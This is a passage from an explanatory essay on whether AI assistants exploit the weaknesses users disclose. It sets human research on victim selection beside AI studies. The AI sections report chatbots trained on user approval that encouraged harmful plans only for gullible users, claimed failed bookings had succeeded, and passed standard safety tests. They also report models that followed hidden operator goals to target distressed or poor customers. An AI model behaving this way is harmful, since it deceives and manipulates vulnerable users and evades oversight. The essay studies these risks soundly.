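The user is equally lonely in both versions, and the difference comes from the instructions. Human annotators checked a sample of the conversations and found that the model pursued its assigned aim. This is good evidence that one model can use the same disclosure in opposite ways. It doesn't show whether a model with no assigned aim would favor one use over the other.

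A harmful goal can also arise without anybody writing it down. Carroll and colleagues describe how to look for one with a diagram that links a system's choices, the things those choices affect and the reward its training maximises. If a path runs from the choices through a user's mood to the reward, the system has an incentive to influence her mood. A video service that rewards its software for total viewing over many months creates such a path, because what the software shows her today can change what she watches later.

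Designers can try to remove the system's incentive to influence the user, for instance by heavily penalising such influence. They can also train the system as if its choices had no effect on her. Neither remedy has to make the system worse at telling what mood she is in, which is what someone who thinks the wrong lies in the use would hope.

But a good goal doesn't make every use of the skill innocent. Wood imagines a patriot who discovers an official's scandalous secret and blackmails him into helping to overthrow a puppet government. The patriot has nothing to gain and may even expect to die, yet he clearly exploits the official. Similarly, some of the assistants in the study by Shen and colleagues had prosocial aims but hid them and were instructed to use manipulative tactics. An assistant that frightened a lonely woman into phoning her sister might help her and still wrong her.

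So the goal matters a great deal, but the means matter too. The view that the wrong lies in the use and not in the skill still holds, because frightening the woman and selling her a subscription are both separate from inferring that she is lonely.

### What it costs not to notice

An assistant that couldn't notice vulnerability would fail the people who most need it to. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Shen and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million, and 0.15% of 700 million is just over a million people.

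OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, and a person who writes about suicide isn't always about to attempt it. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, about 100,000 people a week would be telling a chatbot something dangerous to overlook.

*Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) documents a chatbot overlooking a user's vulnerability. The researchers sent a commercial therapy chatbot a message from an imaginary user who had just lost his job and wanted to know which bridges in New York were above a certain height. The chatbot said it was sorry about the job and then answered the question about bridges. A real user in that state would have received the information from something that presented itself as a source of help, without being asked why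 he wanted it.

On Goodin's principle, if users' lives may depend on how such a chatbot replies, the company that runs it has a duty to make it check for warning signs. The company therefore can't use the excuse that it never noticed them.

A general ban on detecting vulnerability would remove a good deal of protection and might fail to prevent much of the fraud, because fraudsters can manage with cruder detectors than crisis teams can.

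### Who controls the goal, and for how long

A critic could accept all of this and reply that whoever has the skill seldom controls for long what it is used for. A hospital might commission software that notices when patients are lonely, and the supplier might later license it to a company selling funeral insurance. That company could keep the same method of detecting loneliness and only write new instructions, much as Shen and colleagues gave one model several different aims.

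Competition makes this worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gabriel Wollner's idea that a structure can exploit people by leaving someone able to maximise revenue only by taking unfair advantage of others. A manager who refuses to time offers for when customers are lonely may lose sales to a less scrupulous rival, and then lose her job to someone willing to do it.

The reply is too pessimistic about people. Doctors routinely learn their patients' weaknesses, and medicine relies on training, professional rules and the threat of losing a licence to stop them from using that knowledge for anything but treatment. These safeguards sometimes fail, but few patients conclude that doctors should know less about them.

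Software is a harder case because it can pass from a hospital to an insurance company with its skill intact but without the hospital's instructions. A nurse who makes the same move keeps her scruples as well as her skill, and she can refuse to frighten customers. A model that refused to exploit people whatever its operator wanted would be closer to the nurse, provided the next owner couldn't train that refusal away.

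Goodin's work on dependency suggests a way to prevent exploitation that doesn't rely on anyone's scruples. In a passage quoted in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he says that a dependency is exploitable only if four conditions all hold. The relationship must be unequal, the weaker party must need what the stronger one supplies, she must depend on that particular supplier, and the supplier must have discretion over what she gets. Removing any one of these conditions is enough. If the airline had to display the refund next to the voucher, the customer would no longer depend on the assistant to explain what she was giving up, whatever goal the airline had set.

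This works for a refund, which someone can display on a screen. It works less well for a lonely user who needs conversation and attention, because the assistant supplies these itself and its operator has much discretion over how it does so.

In such cases, Goodin's duty to prevent exploitation by others also applies to whoever builds the software. A developer who can foresee that buyers will use a detector to exploit the people it was meant to protect breaches that duty by releasing it without safeguards, even before any buyer has approached anyone. The wrong still lies in the use of the skill, because releasing a detector is one way of using the skill. But a defender of this view cannot tell developers that misuse is entirely someone else's responsibility.

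## Whether people who notice weakness protect or attack

A developer who sells software for detecting loneliness has to guess what buyers will do with it. The guess would be easy if the tendency claim were true, that is, if skill at noticing weakness in itself inclined people to exploit it. Psychologists and sociologists have hardly ever studied that exact question, but since the early 1960s they have studied what happens when a victim comes closer, whom attackers choose, and who is good at spotting an easy target.

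### Moving the victim closer

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram invited members of the public to what he said was a study of learning. Each volunteer, the "teacher", had to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks, up to 450 volts, while an experimenter told him to continue. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram counted how many teachers gave the maximum shock.

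He ran 23 versions, four of which differ mainly in how close the learner was. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, confirmed the counts from Milgram's handwritten data sheets:

| Where the learner was | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Next room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Next room, crying out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Same room, with the teacher holding his hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

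Hearing the learner scream made almost no difference, but having him in the room did. He sat close behind the teacher, so the two weren't literally face to face. In another version the learner was the teacher's friend or relative, and only 3 of 20 teachers continued to the highest shock.

In three versions, the learner mentioned at the start that he had heart trouble. A larger share of teachers went to 450 volts in these versions than in the others (54% against 42%), but the difference disappeared once Haslam and colleagues controlled for other differences between the versions. Telling teachers that the man was unusually fragile seems to have made them neither more nor less likely to go to 450 volts.

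Milgram also ran a version in which the experimenter gave no orders and teachers chose the voltage themselves. The learner was helpless, but only 1 of 40 teachers went to the maximum. If defencelessness by itself made people want to hurt someone, the effect should have appeared in this version.

The proximity results are weaker than their fame suggests. Each version had only 20 or 40 participants. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb notes in Medical Xpress (2024) that Milgram ran the versions as separate experiments at different times, with only men in the ones that varied distance, so something other than distance may explain the drop. Recordings show that the experimenter often departed from his script. Many teachers also seem to have doubted that the set-up was real. Those doubts may have been harder to maintain with the learner in the same room, so closeness may have worked partly by convincing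 people they were hurting someone.

### How attackers get round the face

The American sociologist Randall Collins has studied photographs, videos and eyewitness accounts of confrontations, most of which never turn into fights. In *Micro and Macro Causes of Violence*, Collins (2009) argues that tension and fear usually stop people who confront one another from attacking, or make them attack badly. Soldiers and police officers shoot far less accurately in combat than on the range. Even when people drink, he calculates, only 1% to 7% of episodes lead to violence.

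*Two violent trajectories on the micro-macro continuum* (Collins, 2017) connects this tension with seeing the other person's eyes and expression. People may look angry while a quarrel builds, but when one of them becomes violent, his expression changes to tension and fear.

Collins's account gives some support to the war stories an interviewer once raised with Levinas, about how hard it is to kill someone who looks straight at you. But Collins is describing a racing heart and a rush of adrenaline, which a man may feel as strongly when he faces a stronger opponent as when he faces a weaker one. Unlike the ethical resistance Levinas described, this physical reaction is an ordinary obstacle, and violent people learn techniques to overcome it.

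The most common technique is to attack someone weak. Photographs of riots from all over the world show three to six people beating one person, usually someone who has fallen down. Muggers learn to come from behind, and school bullies pick children without friends. Collins thinks emotional weakness matters more than physical weakness, because a frightened victim doesn't raise the attacker's tension. Rioters' victims often lie with their backs turned, "so that face confrontation no longer exists". Other techniques, such as firing from a distance or pretending to be harmless until the last moment, also avoid face-to-face confrontation.

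On this account, a person's weakness attracts people who are already looking for somebody to attack, but the account doesn't explain why they are looking. Photographs of beatings also leave out everyone who saw a person fall and helped him up. Surveillance cameras record more of those people. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020) examined 93 recordings of public disputes and counted 417 bystanders who intervened and 636 who did not. Intervening doesn't always protect the weaker party, but about two in five bystanders got involved, which is a large share.

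Video evidence also challenges Collins's claim that attackers become violent once they emotionally dominate their victims. In *Dissecting the Role of Dominance in Robberies*, Liebst, Lindegaard and Bernasco (2021) coded 50 surveillance clips of shop and business robberies and found that violence was associated with an absence of dominance. This makes sense if the robber wants the money. A terrified cashier opens the till, so her weakness makes her easier to rob and leaves the robber with no need to hit her.

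In *How to Start a Fight*, Weenink, Tuma and van Bruchem (2022) analysed phone footage of three fights second by second. They describe antagonists who push each other towards violence through gestures and challenges, and they question the role Collins gives to dominance. They also note that he relies mainly on photographs, which can't show the order of events. They chose the three fights because each included an attack on someone who no longer posed a threat, and three such cases are too few to settle the matter.

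Levinas gives two explanations for the temptation to kill, the other's defencelessness and his refusal to submit, and both therefore have some parallel in filmed violence. Collins's rioters attack the man on the ground, while the robbers in the surveillance clips tend to hit people they haven't managed to dominate.

### Choosing a victim by the way people walk

Some researchers have asked criminals whom they would attack. For *Attracting Assault* (1981), Grayson and Stein filmed more than 60 people walking through one of the most dangerous parts of New York City. One group of prisoners convicted of assaulting strangers described the walkers, and the researchers turned their descriptions into a rating scale. A second group of 53 prisoners, whose crimes ranged from simple assault to murder, then used the scale to rate the walkers.

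The prisoners thought older people would make easier targets than younger ones. The walkers they picked out also moved differently, with arms and legs out of step instead of the whole body moving together. The study measured who looked easy to attack, which may not be the same as who gets attacked.

Later researchers tried to check the ratings against people's histories. Wheeler, Book and Costello (2009), in *Psychopathic Traits and Perceptions of Victim Vulnerability*, showed 47 male students clips of 12 people walking. Half of the walkers said they had been bullied or worse. The students imagined they were muggers and rated each walker as a potential victim. They also filled in a questionnaire on psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes callousness, deceit and lack of remorse. Students with higher scores were better at telling victims from non-victims, with a correlation of 0.38,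 where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Book, Costello and Camilleri (2013), in *Psychopathy and Victim Selection*, repeated the test with 47 inmates of a maximum-security prison in Ontario. Inmates who scored higher on the emotional and interpersonal side of psychopathy judged more accurately and more often gave the person's walk as their reason. People who say that psychopaths can pick a victim by her walk usually have this study in mind. But it used the same 12 clips as the first study, so a few unusual walkers could have produced both results.

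Dinkins and Jones (2021), in *Psychopathy and Perception of Vulnerability to Criminal Victimization*, made 32 new clips and recruited 247 students of both sexes. Across the whole group, psychopathic traits had no relationship with accuracy (a correlation of −0.06). The correlation was positive when white men judged white men (0.25) and when Black men judged Black men (0.64), though the second figure comes from about ten people. They conclude that their study largely supports the earlier ones, at least for men judging men of their own race. That reading is generous, because they compared several groups of observers with several groups of walkers, and enough comparisons will produce a few correlations by chance. In some comparisons, people with more psychopathic traits were less accurate.

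Other studies have also reported positive results, including *"Evil" intentions* (Ritchie, Blais and Forth, 2019), which tested 126 undergraduates. But another study, which has the same title as the prison study, *Psychopathy and Victim Selection*, found that people with psychopathic traits also labelled non-victims as victims. Some of their apparent skill at spotting victims may be a tendency to see easy targets everywhere. That tendency would still be useful to a mugger, who, like the fraudster with a list of forum users, loses little by being wrong.

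People without psychopathic traits can do the task too. Blaskovits and Bennell (2019), in *Are we Revealing Hidden Aspects of our Personality When we Walk?*, recorded 28 students as moving points of light, which hid their age, clothes and looks. A sample of 129 ordinary observers largely agreed on who would be an easy victim, and they tended to choose the walkers whose movements matched those Grayson and Stein had identified. Blaskovits and Bennell also mention a 1996 study in which police officers and college students made much the same judgements as the original prisoners. Being able to see who is likely to be mugged would help a mugger, but a police officer's job is to use that skill against muggers.

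Cues to vulnerability are less reliable than popular safety advice implies. Blaskovits and Bennell found that people with a vulnerable walk were more likely to describe themselves as dominant, although researchers had assumed that such a walk expresses a submissive personality. In an earlier study they review, the women whom observers rated as likely victims weren't the ones who reported actual sexual exploitation. In *Victim selection and kinematics*, Gunns, Johnston and Hudson (2002) complained that advice to women to "walk tall" rested on "poorly conducted research".

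Even if the findings about psychopathy were correct, they wouldn't show that skill at judging vulnerability causes harm. Dinkins and Jones came closest to testing this, because they also asked participants about violence they had committed. Across the whole group, the better judges of vulnerability had not committed more kinds of violence than the worse ones. This counts only somewhat against the tendency claim, because the participants were students and the most common offence was having been in a fight. The researchers also gave participants a harmful goal by asking them to imagine being muggers, so the ratings can't show what participants would have done with the same observations in ordinary life.

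### When a baby won't stop crying

A baby's cry is the best human example of a sign of weakness that leads to both care and violence. It gets babies fed, changed and carried, but it also comes before some of the worst injuries that parents inflict. *Prevalence of Infant Shaking Among the Population* (Kato, 2016) describes shaken baby syndrome, in which an adult shakes a baby hard enough to cause severe brain damage, as the result of anger triggered by crying. Crying and shaken baby syndrome both peak at two to three months of age.

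The matching ages don't prove the connection, because babies of that age also have very weak necks and their parents are short of sleep. To get closer to what happens at home, Fujiwara, Yamaoka and Morisaki (2016), in *Self-Reported Prevalence and Risk Factors for Shaking and Smothering Among Mothers*, surveyed 6,487 women who had brought their babies to a four-month health check in Aichi Prefecture, Japan. About two-thirds of the women they approached took part. They asked each mother how often she had shaken or smothered her baby in the past month. In a companion study, *Prevalence of Self-Reported Shaking and Smothering and Their Associations with Co-Sleeping*, most of the mothers who reported shaking or smothering their babies said they had done so only once or twice.

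Mothers may hide violence toward their babies or disagree about what counts as violent shaking. The wording of the questions is another problem. A related Japanese trial, *Effectiveness of an Educational Video in Maternity Wards*, asked mothers how often they had violently shaken the child "when your child is crying and making a scene". Its question about smothering, defined as covering the baby's mouth with a hand or cushion, also specified that the baby was crying. Answers to such questions can show that some mothers react violently to crying, but not how often crying, rather than something else, causes the violence.

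Still, a mother who soothes her baby dozens of times a week and shakes him once has responded to the same cry in opposite ways. This is a very clear case of Butler's point that noticing someone's precariousness can heighten violence, but it is much less clear that the baby's weakness provokes her. She wants the noise to stop, and feeding him or smothering him may each stop it. In the companion study, smothering was more common in homes with grandparents, and the researchers suggest that Japanese parents worry about the crying disturbing other people. A mother who covers her baby's mouth may therefore be thinking more about them than about the baby.

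She isn't exploiting him either, since she gains nothing from his helplessness. It mainly makes her loss of temper far more dangerous than it would be with an older child.

New mothers learn from the trial's video that crying normally peaks in the second month and then declines. The video uses a computer simulation and a doll to show what shaking does to a baby's brain. Its designers evidently expect parents who understand how fragile a baby is to be less likely to hurt him, which is the opposite of what the tendency claim implies.

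### Reading a feeling and being moved by it

Psychologists divide empathy into two parts. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person thinks or feels, while *affective empathy* is feeling something in response. A poker player who can tell that his opponent is nervous has cognitive empathy but may have no affective empathy. Cognitive empathy is close to what detection means here. Affective empathy is not quite the same as recognition, because a nurse at the end of a long shift can accept a patient's claim on her without feeling much.

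If the two always came together, anyone skilled at finding a person's weak point would also be reluctant to exploit it. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies with 5,328 participants to see how both relate to the "dark triad" of personality traits. These are psychopathy, narcissism (self-importance and entitlement) and Machiavellianism (cold, calculating manipulation), at levels found in the general population.

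People with stronger traits of psychopathy, Machiavellianism or narcissism reported less affective empathy (correlations of −0.35, −0.29 and −0.13, respectively). Cognitive empathy, the ability to read others, had no reliable relationship with narcissism and a very slight negative one with Machiavellianism (−0.09). The research on psychopathy conflicts, as some clinical studies found this ability intact but a recent meta-analysis found it impaired.

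So the two kinds of empathy do not always go together. Manipulative people seem to care less than others about what their victims feel, but there is little sign in these averages that they understand those feelings better. *Individuals with Psychopathic Traits and Poor Attitudes towards Animals Can Recognise Infant Features But Give Them Reduced Attentional Priority* reports a similar gap in an experiment, where participants could recognise infant features but were less inclined to look at them.

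These correlations are modest. The strongest accounts for only about 12% of the variation in affective empathy, and results differed considerably between studies. Most of the studies also relied on questionnaires. Shukla and Upadhyay cite evidence that self-reported empathy reflects how much people want to empathise more than how well they do it, which is a serious problem when measuring a skill.

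The 2026 study *Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence* calls cognitive empathy a "value-neutral capacity" that can serve helpful or exploitative ends, depending on a person's motives. It says affective empathy is widely thought to inhibit harm directly. Dark empaths are people who combine dark traits with high empathy. According to Shukla and Upadhyay, earlier research found them less aggressive than people with dark traits and little empathy. This is the opposite of what one would expect if skill at reading others made people harmful, but dark empaths may also feel more for others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the skill.

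Affective empathy isn't always protective, either. Some psychologists count *personal distress* as a form of it. In personal distress, another person's suffering upsets the observer and turns her attention to her own discomfort, as when a parent can't bear a child's crying any longer.

### What the evidence can say about Levinas

Evidence of how people behave can't show whether the face forbids killing. If all of Milgram's teachers had gone to 450 volts, they would still have been wrong, and Levinas would have said they had disobeyed the face. The 28 teachers who refused to go on holding the learner's hand to the plate don't prove him right either, because they may have obeyed the face or may have been squeamish.

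Most of the other studies don't involve a face in Levinas's sense. Someone judging a walker shown as dots of light sees only a person's outward appearance, and very little of it. In Dinkins and Jones's clips, the walkers moved away from the camera, so raters couldn't see their features either. The walkers couldn't speak to the raters, ask them for anything or object to the rating. Milgram's learner could at least cry out, although he was acting.

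The evidence does bear on the psychological claims that people attach to the philosophy. If exposure to a suffering person reliably produced responsibility, it would be hard to explain why 12 teachers held the learner's hand down. The claim that defencelessness generally produces an urge to kill is also hard to reconcile with the fact that 39 of 40 teachers stopped short of the maximum when left to choose for themselves. People's behaviour in these studies depended heavily on what they wanted and what others told them to do, which roughly fits Burggraeve's emphasis on the onlooker.

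### From people to software

It would be a mistake to apply these percentages to a chat assistant. The tension Collins describes depends on having a body, and so does the exhaustion of a parent who hasn't slept. A program has neither, so it lacks some of people's reasons for attacking and some of their reasons for holding back.

Callous people do harm when they also want something, such as money, sex or control. A program might resemble a psychopath in detecting distress without being moved by it, but studies of human personality can't show whether the program has anything that functions like those wants.

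The human evidence applies more directly to the people who run the software. In one version of Milgram's experiment, the volunteer only read out the words while somebody else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 volunteers stayed until the end. An airline manager who tells an assistant to promote vouchers is in a somewhat similar position. She never hears the customer say that money is tight, and she leaves the assistant to give the advice.

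## Whether AI models exploit the weaknesses users disclose

A company can train a chatbot to get something out of the people it talks to, even though the chatbot itself has no use for money, sex or control. Approval is the easiest thing to train for. Many chat assistants show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and a developer can use the ratings as training data. The ratings are free, and users who like the replies tend to come back. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from such ratings.

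### Training a chatbot to win approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers retrained the chatbot to give more of the kinds of reply that users had approved of and fewer of the others.

In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. At first, the researchers made every user approve of encouragement. The chatbot had almost always responded sensibly before this training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging the users' plans.

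Many real people would rather hear an unwelcome truth from a therapist, so the researchers split the users into two groups and gave the chatbot a short description of each user. "Gameable" users seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they still approved of encouragement. The others seemed independent and rated sound advice higher.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It would have lost the approval of the other 98% by encouraging everybody, so a chatbot scored highest if it could tell the two groups apart. The result held when the descriptions no longer called the gameable users gullible, which suggests that the chatbot could identify them by other differences.

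Williams and colleagues didn't tell the chatbot to look for gullible users or to harm them, but they created users who rewarded harm and gave the chatbot a written description of each one. Gullibility would be harder to spot in a real conversation. They reply that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users approve of bad advice. That is plausible, since most people have at some time thanked a friend for agreeing with a bad idea.

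### Why the safeguards only partly worked

Williams and colleagues tried to fix this problem by adding more examples of safe behaviour to the training data, but this didn't help much, even when such examples made up 75% of the data.

It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was gone. These tests measure toxic language and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored about the same as the original model. A test for general bad behaviour can easily miss a chatbot that behaves badly only with a few users of a particular kind.

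The researchers also had another model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This worked better but not reliably. In a second setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, and the booking software failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Filtering stopped the lie, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as dishonest. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

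The researchers also asked the trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. When it encouraged a harmful plan, it nearly always justified doing so by appealing to the user's well-being. Stated concern for a user is therefore poor evidence of care, even when the user was never meant to see it. Nor do these justifications show that the chatbot believed it was helping, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

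### Adding a hidden goal

Most businesses that use a chat assistant write instructions for it rather than train it, as the airline did when it asked its assistant to promote vouchers. Jiang and colleagues tested how such instructions affect 15 existing models, including several from OpenAI's GPT family and Google's Gemini family.

The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions in 12 areas of life, such as health, housing and travel, each with two options. To find out which option a model preferred, they asked it up to 20 times with no goal in its instructions, and they kept the decision only if at least 80% of the clear answers agreed. They then made the other option the operator's goal, so a model that recommended that option was departing from its usual advice.

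Each customer disclosed one of four situations, and a matched customer stated the opposite. The models answered both customers under five kinds of instruction. One contained no goal, one stated the goal plainly, one told the model to hide the goal, one described the goal as approved company policy, and one offered the model points for success and asked it to consider what the customer wanted and feared. Models replied twice in each case, giving 80 replies for every decision a model kept and 619,600 in total.

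Two other language models judged whether each reply pushed the operator's option and whether it exploited what the customer had disclosed. They agreed well about pushing but only moderately about exploitation. Two people checked 300 replies. When they agreed with each other, the judges' shared verdict matched theirs 96% of the time. The labels are probably reliable enough for comparing large groups of replies, but less reliable for accusing a company over one conversation.

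### How to measure targeting

If a model exploits the disclosure in 30% of its replies to customers who say money is tight, it may be treating all customers this way rather than targeting those with less money. It can also use a well-off customer's statement that money is no problem as a reason to buy the more expensive option, which Jiang and colleagues also count as exploitation.

Their measure, written τ (the Greek letter tau), therefore compares two increases. Here is an example with invented rates:

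| Customer | Exploitative replies with no goal | With the operator's goal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money is tight | 4% | 30% | 26 points |
| Money is not an issue | 3% | 17% | 14 points |

The operator's goal increases exploitation of both customers, but by 12 percentage points more for the one who is short of money (τ = 26 − 14 = 12). This *difference-in-differences* excludes whatever the model does without a goal and whatever the goal makes it do to customers in general.

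A model can therefore exploit customers a good deal even when τ is zero, because zero means only that the vulnerable customer fares no worse than the matched one. A negative τ means that the goal increases exploitation more for the matched customer.

### Which weaknesses the models used

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal. The nine models that anyone can run recommended the option that served the goal in 13.9% of replies when given no goal, and in 54.1% when the instructions stated one plainly. Offering points for success increased this to 69.3%. The three Gemini models followed a plainly stated goal in 86% to 91% of replies.

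Twelve of the 15 also targeted customers who said they were distressed or short of money. The table gives τ in percentage points for the nine freely available models combined. An asterisk marks values that could easily be zero.

| What the customer disclosed | Goal stated plainly | Goal hidden | Points for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 | 0.4* | 11.6 |
| Shortage of money | 10.4 | 10.2 | 15.8 |
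| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 | −0.7* | −8.4 |
| Nobody to talk it through with | 0.0* | −2.0 | −0.4* |

These are averages, and some models did worse. When the goal was stated plainly, the newest Gemini model had a τ of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for shortage of money.

The effect of each weakness depended on the operator's goal. When the goal was to sell a more expensive or faster option, distress increased exploitation by 14.5 points and shortage of money by only 5.7. When the goal was to get the customer to skip a protective step, such as an inspection or a second opinion, shortage of money increased exploitation by 12.7 points and distress by only 1.7. This makes commercial sense, because a worried person may pay to stop worrying, while someone short of money has a reason to skip anything that costs extra.

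Skipping a protective step can do much more harm than a $270 loss. In one scenario, the operator wanted a customer with a head injury to sleep at home instead of going to an emergency department. A Gemini model used the customer's anxiety as a reason for them to rest.

The negative values for customers who knew little are harder to interpret. They may arise because an assistant can easily flatter knowledgeable customers by telling them they know enough to skip the inspection. The models still sometimes exploited customers' disclosure that they had nobody to talk to, most often by offering to be the one the customer could rely on. They also targeted these customers slightly when selling a costlier option (2.7 points). A customer who has nobody to ask about a laptop isn't necessarily lonely, so the experiment provides little evidence about assistants designed for companionship.

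Telling the models to hide the goal halved the rate of pushing among the freely available ones, to 26.2%. It did not protect customers who were short of money, and the GPT and Gemini models targeted those customers more strongly than when the goal was stated plainly.

### Two models that behaved differently

OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini pushed a plainly stated goal in 66.9% of replies and targeted customers much as the freely available models did. The later GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% of replies. Its τ for shortage of money was −6.7 points, and −12.0 when it could earn points for success. GPT-6.1-sol, the newest of the three, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction.

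In one scenario, an airline wanted its assistant to sell seat selection for $120 on a short return trip. When the customer said that money was extremely tight, GPT-5.4-mini advised her not to pay. It had noticed the same thing as the voucher assistant and had a similar instruction, but it used the information to protect her.

GPT-5.4-mini still pushed the operator's option in nearly a third of replies, and its negative τ means only that the goal led it to exploit comfortable customers more than poor ones. The experiment can't show what OpenAI changed between the models, but it shows that a model can register hardship and receive a commercial goal without using the hardship to serve that goal. Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers can build safeguards into the model itself.

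### Whether an outsider can tell

Neither the customer nor a regulator reading her complaint sees the operator's instructions, so Jiang and colleagues tried to recognise exploitation from the conversation alone. They trained small language models on labelled replies from the freely available models, then tested them on new scenarios and on replies from GPT and Gemini models that weren't in the training data.

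The best detector correctly classified 79% of replies as exploitative pushes or ordinary sales talk from the reply alone, and 83% when it also had the customer's message. Guessing would score 50% on these test sets, and general-purpose models not trained for the task scored 62% at most.

Reading the customer's message helps a detector because the same words can exploit one person and not another. The researchers replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite and had the judges label the conversation again. Among the 4,226 replies whose label changed, a detector that saw only the reply could do no better than guess, while one that read both sides was right 96% of the time. Many of the altered conversations read oddly, but the second detector was still right 94% of the time on those the judges considered natural.

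A detector in real use would face far more innocent replies than exploitative ones. In one more realistic sample, 9.1% of replies were exploitative pushes. A detector found 63% of them, and 63% of the replies it flagged were exploitative. In 1,000 such replies, it would find about 57 of the 91 exploitative ones and wrongly flag about 34 others. That accuracy could help someone decide which conversations to read, but it wouldn't justify automatic fines.

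The detectors also missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of the matched ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because assistants also mention a customer's distress or money troubles when they sympathise, so comforting and exploitative sentences share most of their words. The detectors did worse on any weakness missing from their training, so a regulator who trained one on money troubles and distress couldn't assume it would recognise the exploitation of grief.

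Finding out who is responsible is harder still. Models sometimes push an option even when they haven't been given a goal, so an exploitative reply doesn't prove that the operator asked for anything. When models were instructed to hide their goal, the detectors could hardly distinguish replies with a goal from those without, and two human annotators did little better, at 56% and 66% on a sample of 50 replies. Training on examples of hidden goals improved the detectors considerably, but their performance dropped again on styles of hiding they hadn't been trained on.

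### What hidden goals do to people

Jiang and colleagues measured what assistants wrote, but not whether customers took the advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One group consulted a neutral AI adviser. A second group's adviser had the hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third group's adviser had both a hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics.

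In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either hidden-goal adviser, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the financial decisions, the rate was about 60% with either hidden-goal adviser. The paper gives both 28% and 36% as the rate for the neutral adviser in the financial decisions, but the gap is large either way. People who used the neutral adviser also switched to the best option in roughly three cases out of ten.

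Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, in the version of the study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, participants had roughly five to eight times the odds of preferring the inferior option when their adviser had a hidden goal. Most still called these advisers helpful, though some suspected an ulterior motive, including 29% of those who discussed purchases with the adviser that had a list of tactics.

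The list of tactics hardly affected how often people switched to a harmful option. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, reached a similar result with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on questions of public policy, finance and health. One version had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Another had the same goal but was told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side.

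In the policy conversations, the first version used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Giving the model a goal was therefore enough to produce some manipulation that nobody had asked for. But the version that manipulated more often usually did not change more minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, perhaps because they put people off or because the model used them more on people who were already resisting.

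Shen and colleagues found something similar in conversations with assistants that had either harmful or helpful hidden aims. They applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation, and the tactics these methods found did not correspond to how far people's beliefs moved. A detector that counts tactics may therefore measure how badly the assistant behaved, which matters, but not how much it affected people.

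AI models can also influence people who aren't vulnerable. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent that secretly favoured one of two defensible methods. The agent argued honestly for its preferred method, and the specialists followed it 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Knowing about a conflict of interest may help less than one would hope. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. The share who chose the better fund fell from 64% to 34% when a chatbot promoted the worse one, and telling people that the bank had a financial interest made no difference. This casts some doubt on the view that manipulation works mainly by being covert,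 because it suggests that the airline customer might take the voucher even after learning about the airline's instructions.

None of these experiments shows that exploiting a disclosed weakness works better than ordinary pressure. Sabour and colleagues had good ethical reasons to exclude people whose health made them vulnerable to distress, but critics worry most about these people. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful choices about purchases, though the researchers examined several traits and most of the other links they report could be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues cite conflicting studies on tailoring messages to individuals. In one, tailoring made messages significantly more persuasive, while in another it had only small effects.

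If exploitation adds little to sales, the airline would have sold nearly as many vouchers with an assistant that ignored customers' finances, and banning assistants from noticing hardship would prevent less harm than it seems to.

### From experiments to real customers

Jiang and colleagues used single messages in English about invented companies. A real customer can ask a second question, and the answer may expose a bad recommendation or make it more convincing. In every case they tested, the operator's goal conflicted with the model's usual advice, whereas many real companies sell things that suit their customers.

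The experiments can't show how many companies give their assistants goals like these. Jiang and colleagues mention that more than 10,000 websites already run chatbots from outside suppliers, and they cite a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites that found manipulative design on 11% of them. Some operators would presumably use a chat assistant to manipulate customers too, but this is a guess.

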